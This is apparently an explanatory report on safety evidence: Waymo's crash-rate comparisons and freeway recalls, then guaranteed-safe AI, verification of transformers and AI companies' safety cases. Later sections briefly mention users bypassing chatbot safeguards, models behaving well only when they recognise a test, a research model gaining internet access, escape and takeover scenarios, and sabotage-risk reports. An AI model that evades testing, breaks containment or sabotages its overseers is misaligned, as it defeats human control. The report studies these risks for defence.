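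| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. The improvement is greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It is smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 compared with an expected 169, partly because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

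Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. They found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, then repeated the comparison at 56.7 million miles for eleven crash types.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, then divide the count by the miles people drove on the same kinds of road.

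The researchers count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has done equally badly, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers raise the injury-crash rate for human drivers to compensate. They make no such correction to the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

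The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose a city centre has 6 crashes per million miles and the suburbs have 2. If people do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with 5.0. Waymo weights the benchmark this way, using its own mileage in each small area.

### What critics dispute

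The comparison depends heavily on the benchmark, and the most debatable part of the benchmark is its road mix. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Philip Koopman, the main author of the UL 4600 safety standard, warns against comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk driving. Waymo's adjustment covers location but not time of day, and its cities get little or no snow.

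The best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 with human driving across each whole urban area, without weighting by neighbourhood. The study's human injury rate for San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Much of the gap arises because the study includes Oakland and other surrounding areas and does not correct for unreported crashes. Even against this lower rate, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though that figure is based on only five crashes. Across all four cities, it had 81% fewer.

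**Under-reporting** distorts the comparison in the other direction, because Waymo has had to report minor crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't. Teoh and colleagues read 736 official reports from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than people did. This method is subjective, but it doesn't require an estimate of how many crashes people leave unreported. Waymo's own injury result includes a correction for under-reporting, but without it the 82% reduction would still be about 74%.

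A harder problem is that **Waymo supplies the data**. It writes the descriptions of its own crashes and publishes its mileage voluntarily, and no national rule requires other companies to publish theirs. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash descriptions from all the driverless-car companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model's classification matched in only 7, apparently because it followed the company's framing. Nearly half of the crashes with a named police agency looked too minor to report, almost always because the description didn't mention the police.

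Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description, so they may have counted too few Waymo crashes. If they missed half, Waymo's overall rate would still be 37% below the human one. Waymo replies that anyone can recalculate its figures from public files, and that the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate incomplete reports. A company could more easily word a description in its own favor than hide an injury or a deployed airbag, so the injury figures are more trustworthy than the total number of crashes.

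Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Injuries occurred in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable human ones. Counting only occupied cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best answer is that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. Putting fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless empty cars add much traffic.

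The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". In simulation, Waymo uses a stricter standard and compares its cars with an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. The real-world crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Injuries and deaths

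There is strong evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference, and an independent group found a similar reduction with a much lower benchmark. The result also holds for serious injuries, which are rarer. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is at least about 87%, with 95% confidence.

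Deaths are another matter. Waymo doesn't report them separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The conclusion would depend on how many of the three crashes were fatal:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Teoh and colleagues' data give a human rate of 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city roads other than freeways. Waymo's cars would be demonstrably better than that if they had been in at most one fatal crash, but chance could explain the difference if they had been in two or three. RAND's human rate of 1.09 counts deaths on all roads rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing that Waymo's rate is lower.

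Waymo's cars have no drunk or distracted drivers and are designed to obey speed limits, which are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's own simulation of its own software.

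### Safer than a driver, compared with an airliner

At an average of 30 miles per hour, the human death rate becomes

1.09 × 10^−8 per mile × 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.3 × 10^−7 per hour

or about one death in three million hours. That is some 330 times the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. A car that killed 95% fewer people would still exceed the limit by a factor of 16.

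The comparison is a little unfair to cars. The aviation limit applies to a single failure condition, and EASA's target for all of an airliner's systems together is one catastrophic failure in ten million hours. The rate for human drivers is only three times that. The road figure also includes deaths that no vehicle's equipment could have prevented. But one catastrophic failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people.

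Whatever the fair ratio is, Waymo's record can't show that its cars meet the aviation figure. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, they have driven for about 9 million hours, and they would need a clean record over 3 billion hours, or 90 billion miles. At the fleet's average monthly mileage since January 2025, that would take about 600 years.

### Whether old miles count for new software

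Waymo combines the miles driven by every software version and by two generations of its driving system. It argues that splitting the record would leave too little data in each part, and that most of the miles are recent anyway. About 80% of them do date from after 2024. But a passenger rides with the latest version, and a small change can introduce a dangerous fault, as Airbus believes happened with the A320's L104 software.

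Restarting the count after each software update is feasible only for the more common outcomes. Waymo's cars have averaged about 2.8 million miles a week since January 2025. At that pace, they would need five weeks without a serious-injury crash to rule out, with 95% confidence, that an update had made them as likely as people to cause a serious injury. Ruling out a human rate of fatal crashes would take 48 weeks without a fatal crash, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

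Waymo responds that the record mainly supports its process for approving releases. The company tests each version before release, and a good record afterwards suggests that the tests work. The argument is reasonable, and stronger than it would be for a single product, because many versions have passed through the process. But like the argument from past successes in aircraft software, it depends on the next version, and the roads it will drive on, being similar to the earlier ones.

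### Freeways, closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven few freeway miles, so the 82% figure is not evidence of safety on freeways. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

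The improvements didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Three cars drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car used the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

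On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV did this by restricting Waymo's deployment permit, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, and it had no remedy as of 30 November. Waymo had also issued a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year.

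Waymo points out that nobody was hurt on the freeways and that there were no collisions, which is also why none of these incidents appears in a crash rate. Even if some had caused crashes, the average rate might not have revealed the problem. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of roadworks once every million miles, mishandles it every time, and causes a serious injury in one of every 20 cases. That would add 0.05 serious crashes per million miles to Waymo's 0.01, and the total of 0.06 would still be 71% below the human benchmark.

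Human drivers make such mistakes too, but when one driver misunderstands the signs, many others usually understand them. Cars in a fleet share software, so a design fault can send several of them into the same construction zone, as seems to have happened near Burlingame. Koopman argues that such concentrations of risk matter as much to the public as the overall rate. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October after this one crash, which would barely have changed its average.

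### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to address what the averages miss. The overall goal of Waymo's safety case is to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Its engineers break that goal down by hazard, set acceptance criteria, and check each new configuration against them before release. The tests cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour, and how the company runs the service. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the comparison with human drivers as "just one among many" of Waymo's methods. Waymo uses the crash record mainly to check, after release, whether its earlier judgments were right.

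The claim that a car will not enter a closed lane might rest on three narrower claims: the cameras detect cones and signs, the planning software treats them as a barrier, and the car stops or requests help from a remote worker if it cannot determine whether a lane is closed. Engineers could support each claim with simulations, track tests and supervised driving. An 82% reduction in city injuries would not support any of them, but eleven entries into closed lanes in six weeks would show that at least one is false, even though nobody was hurt.

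UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, sets out what such a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It requires the developer to state its claims, justify them, and consider long lists of hazards that others have overlooked, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles. The developer must also choose measurable indicators that would reveal a false claim in service, such as how often the vehicle enters a closed lane per million miles. When the software changes, the developer has to work out which parts of the argument are affected and renew the evidence for them. This is a more useful way to treat miles driven before the change than counting all of them or none, though it depends on knowing what a retrained network now does differently.

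The standard requires an independent assessment, but the assessors may work for the developer if they are sufficiently separate from the project. Following the standard is voluntary. American federal regulators have traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. The European Union requires official approval of fully automated vehicles, which includes a review of the manufacturer's safety evidence. California's approach is between these two, since the state requires a permit that it can restrict. Before Waymo's cars can return to the state's freeways, the company must give the DMV enough evidence that they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely.

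## Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI and language models

Waymo's cars do one job, so the company can count crashes per mile and list the hazards of the road. Language models answer questions on almost any subject and increasingly operate computers by themselves, so nobody can list their hazards in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently powerful AI should still have to give quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Clark Barrett, co-creator of Reluplex.

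They don't think testing can provide such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A tester also can't easily rule out that a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

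The world model is the main addition to ordinary software verification. The closed-loop proofs about collision avoidance already needed a small world model to describe how the aircraft move.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Component | Low grade | Intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
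| Specification, 0 to 7 | 1: human judges rely on their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 1: improvised tests | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A system without a world model is at level 0, the lowest on the first scale, if its developers left their assumptions about the world unstated, and at level 5, the highest, if they don't need any. seL4's proof treats user programs somewhat as in level 5, because it lets them do anything with their own data.

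Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier measures how much of the system's possible behaviour its search has covered, and a level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct if the world model is accurate.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*. They call building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to provably satisfy requirements that people set "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". If only a proof counts as a guarantee, the claim is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a system. Both also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which more cautiously recommends a portfolio of methods and says that partial successes, such as tamper-proof sensors, would be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

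### A controller for a power grid

A much simplified power grid shows the method working. The grid's frequency should stay close to 50 hertz. Let x be the present deviation in hertz. A neural network reads x and tells a set of batteries to supply or absorb power, which changes the frequency by u(x) over the next second. Customers switching appliances on and off change it by an unpredictable amount d:

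next x = x + u(x) + d, where d is between −0.1 and 0.1

This line is the world model. The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier has to show that for every x in that range, x + u(x) lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The customers then can't push the next deviation beyond 0.5, and the same argument applies to every later second. Suppose the engineers trained the network to halve the deviation, and a verifier proves that its orders are always within 0.1 of the correct value. In the worst case, x + u(x) is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so the specification holds.

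A real grid has far too many variables for this, and its safe states don't form a neat interval. For such cases, Ammann suggests in *Safeguarded AI* training a second network to act as a certificate. One such certificate gives every state of the grid a score, with every starting state below 1 and every dangerous state at 1 or more. If the score never rises from one step to the next, the grid can't reach a dangerous state. Finding a valid certificate may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so the engineers can leave the search to an AI they don't trust.

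The specification and the verifier both succeed here, and the remaining risk is in the world model. If a large power station fails and the frequency drops by 0.3 hertz in a second, a deviation that started at −0.5 could end at −0.65. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about d would be false. Ammann therefore describes systems with a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor would detect that d had left its range and hand control to the backup, which needs its own proof for larger disturbances. Switching the controller off instead could make matters worse.

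### A chatbot that must not cause harm

Dalrymple and colleagues use the chatbot as their own example of a hard case. The specification is that it never gives harmful advice.

Suppose a user asks how many painkillers to take, and the chatbot gives the dose on the packet. That is good advice for most adults but may injure someone with liver disease who hasn't mentioned it. The answer is the same in both cases, so no rule about the text alone can distinguish the safe case from the harmful one. The world model would have to include the user's body, what they already take, and how they will interpret the answer.

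The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. They would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, and the chatbot could still give harmful advice that it believed to be harmless.

A third option is a proxy, such as "never recommend more than the maximum dose on the packet". This is precise enough to check, at least when the answer is in a fixed format. But a chatbot could follow the rule and still recommend two cold remedies that contain the same drug, each within the limit on its packet. Such gaps matter more when a capable system is optimising against the rule, because it may find answers its designers never considered.

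The chatbot proposal therefore stalls at the specification step, whether or not a verifier could handle a network of that size. A faster verifier would help the grid engineers much more than the chatbot's developers.

### Objections and replies

**Harm is hard to define.** The proponents agree, but reply that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions. Many of these compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann, for instance, mentions limits on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. If a patient has a 10% chance of dying untreated and a 2% chance with a drug, recommending the drug meets such a limit. But a chatbot that refuses to mention the drug also meets it, because refusing is doing nothing. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and that choice determines which answers count as harmful.

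The proponents also suggest rules that are stricter than necessary, such as giving an AI no incentive to influence the outside world. That could suit an AI that only proves theorems, but it would make a general assistant safe largely by preventing it from being useful.

Their last reply is that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. Training does need some measure of success. But training on a slightly wrong measure can still produce a useful assistant, whereas a proof based on a slightly wrong definition of harm doesn't guarantee that the assistant is harmless.

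**No world model is complete.** *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of the proposal, compares it with the models that structural engineers use to calculate forces in bridges and buildings. The essay objects that the proponents hope to go far beyond such models and obtain strong proofs about the physical world. The record of bridges partly supports both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. But engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, and they don't claim to have proved that a bridge will stand.

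The proponents' best answer is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A grid controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% for a day and 55% for a week. A 99.9% guarantee for one day needs an ε of about one in 86 million. To confirm that by observation with 95% confidence, engineers would have to watch the grid for about eight years without seeing the model fail, and the grid couldn't change in that time. The formula doesn't overstate the guarantee, but engineers who use it face the problem Butler and Finelli described for flight software, which is that confirming such a low failure rate by testing takes too long to be practical.

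Nobody can model people accurately, so the proponents suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This works when the safety property still holds for a large set. For example, an operating-system kernel can protect its memory from any program. The approach rarely works for advice, because hardly any advice is safe for a reader who may do anything with it.

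They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way it could cause harm. The AI's model could also be one that people can't read or check.

**Physical inputs can't be certified.** A proof starts from a description of the present situation based on sensor readings, which can be wrong, for example when a metro train's wheels slide. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems through the hardware they run on, for example by reading one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the next row.

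Tegmark and Omohundro respond by proposing to extend the proofs to hardware. Simple sensors, memory chips and processors would each come with a physics-based proof that the part meets its specification and reveals any tampering. A sensor might erase its secret keys if somebody opened it, so that an intruder could not use them to sign false readings. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems and combine the proofs. Omohundro also proposes that they specify a class of adversaries and design the system so that no member of that class can break it. This class plays the same role in security as a fault hypothesis does in fault tolerance, and the guarantee likewise does not cover an attacker outside it.

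Such hardware could show that a reading came from an undamaged thermometer, but not that the thermometer was measuring the room rather than a heater somebody had placed beside it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede a related point, that even with perfect knowledge of physics, nobody could tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

Critics have also pointed out that few companies use formal methods and that some questions about programs have no general solution. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies that more powerful adversaries and better tools may soon lead more companies to use formal methods, and that designers should build systems whose safety they can verify. No method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but a designer can choose a program for which a proof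 exists. The cost of software proofs has fallen since then, which supports Omohundro's point about tools but doesn't make harm easier to define or sensors easier to trust.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's original budget as £59 million. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

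Part of that plan was to train specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that better tools for them would be a wiser investment. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million budget to the tools. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who has become a technical advisor, as director.

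In May 2026, Ammann gave a second reason for changing course, which was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By May it had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. The tools are meant to let many AI agents build and check formal models together, and to help people review the specifications and assumptions. Power grids and medical devices remain possible later applications. The programme ends in late 2027, and so far it has published mostly a research plan with a list of funded teams, rather than a controller running under a guarantee.

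The retreat from gatekeepers is largely a judgment about politics, so it isn't evidence that the mathematics failed. But the choice of cybersecurity fits the pattern in the two examples above, because engineers can often write an exact specification for software.

### Proofs about transformers

A few researchers have tried to prove how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, behaves on all its inputs. Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues did this for a tiny transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability means studying a network's internal numbers to work out the method it has learned.

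Their one-layer transformer has roughly 8,000 learned numbers. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points. A computer can prove a copy's accuracy by trying all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, but this method is impractical when there are far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, a prompt of 1,000 fragments has 10^5,000 possible versions.

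The researchers therefore looked for shorter proofs that use the network's learned method. The network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. Its output is a weighted mixture of contributions from the four numbers, so the worst mixture comes from an extreme case in which the smaller numbers are alike. The proof then only has to consider 64^3 (about 262,000) combinations of the largest number, the last number and one smaller number. It still guarantees an accuracy above 95% on average, while the true accuracy is close to 100%.

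Even shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, around 80% for some and less than half for the shortest. The researchers trace this to small irregularities in the learned numbers that no explanation accounts for. If 10,000 such errors each have a size of 1 and a random sign, they typically add up to about 100, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 10,000. In a network with many layers, these allowances would compound.

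*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later applied the idea to small networks that learn operations from algebra. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of how such networks work gave no useful guarantee. Compact proofs can therefore test whether researchers have understood a network, which may be the proofs' main use for now.

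These results are far from applying to a language model. A model with 100 billion parameters is about 12 million times larger than the one that finds the largest of four numbers. A chatbot also lacks a complete specification like "the largest of four numbers."

### Proofs about outputs and surrounding software

Developers don't have to prove anything about a language model if they can check each of its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to Rust. The model writes the translation, and a verifier accepts it only with a proof that the two programs behave alike. The model can be unreliable or even hostile, because the verifier will reject a bad translation. The approach works for code, proofs and some kinds of plan, but not for ordinary conversation, which has no exact standard to check an answer against.

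Another possibility is to verify the software that runs the model. Keystone, a project that Safeguarded AI funds at Imperial College London, EPFL and elsewhere, is building a server for language models with machine-checked proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that many customers' questions pass through the same processor, so a fault could leak one customer's data to another or stop the service for everyone. A proof could rule out such a leak, but the model could still give customers dangerous advice.

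RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that use partitions, one-way data links and formal methods to protect models from foreign governments. It describes the technology as ready. Components of these kinds have earned the highest Common Criteria levels. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance, partly because AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on.

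Hardening could also limit an escaped model. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that such a model would have more trouble taking over if the power grid were harder to attack. Such proofs are useful regardless of how the model behaves, but they don't improve its behavior. A company that called its AI "formally verified" because it runs on a verified server would repeat the mistake of companies that called whole libraries verified.

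NIST (2026) uses a proof based on Kurt Gödel's logic to argue that operators should continuously monitor and update AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitoring, to detect when the world model no longer matches reality.

### Safety cases at AI companies

AI companies can't yet prove that their models are safe, so some write safety cases instead. OpenAI introduced them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused work on its most capable models. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

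Outsiders could test some of the document's claims. It says that OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor could time the halt, and engineers could try to prove that no network path exists. If a million independent attempts to break out had failed, the 3/T rule would put the chance of success below about 3 in a million per attempt, for attackers no better than those models. Whether a model would try to break out is a question about its behaviour, for which the evidence is mainly tests and expert judgment.

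*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts both expert judgment and formal proof as evidence. Experts may estimate the likelihood of a failure or work through hypothetical accidents, and should state how uncertain they are and how much they agree. Reviewers of a formal proof should check that the verified model matches the system in use. When a safety case combines the two, its strength is limited by the step that depends on judgment.

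The clearest difference from an awarded grade is who decides. A national body issues a Common Criteria certificate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management may accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These people know more about the models than any outsider, but they work for or govern the company that wants to release the models.

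Outside evaluators do sometimes review AI developers' safety arguments. In October 2025 Anthropic argued in a published report that the risk of sabotage by its recent models was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, broadly agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Its review was useful, but METR had no authority to refuse a certificate.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. The framework also draws on ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. An organisation can manage its work carefully and still build an unsafe model, so compliance with that standard is even more indirect evidence of safety than a software level under DO-178C.

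Pressure for more independent scrutiny of AI is growing. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reports on a survey of national-security practitioners. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues for enforceable standards and independent oversight in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. OpenAI says in its *AI policy window* that it supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

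Independent auditors would still need a standard to audit against. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the company introduced in 2023, as a type of safety integrity level (SIL). Both require more care as the danger rises. But Anthropic defined its own levels and decides which one applies to each model. Its levels also don't specify a failure rate that an assessor could check, as SILs do.
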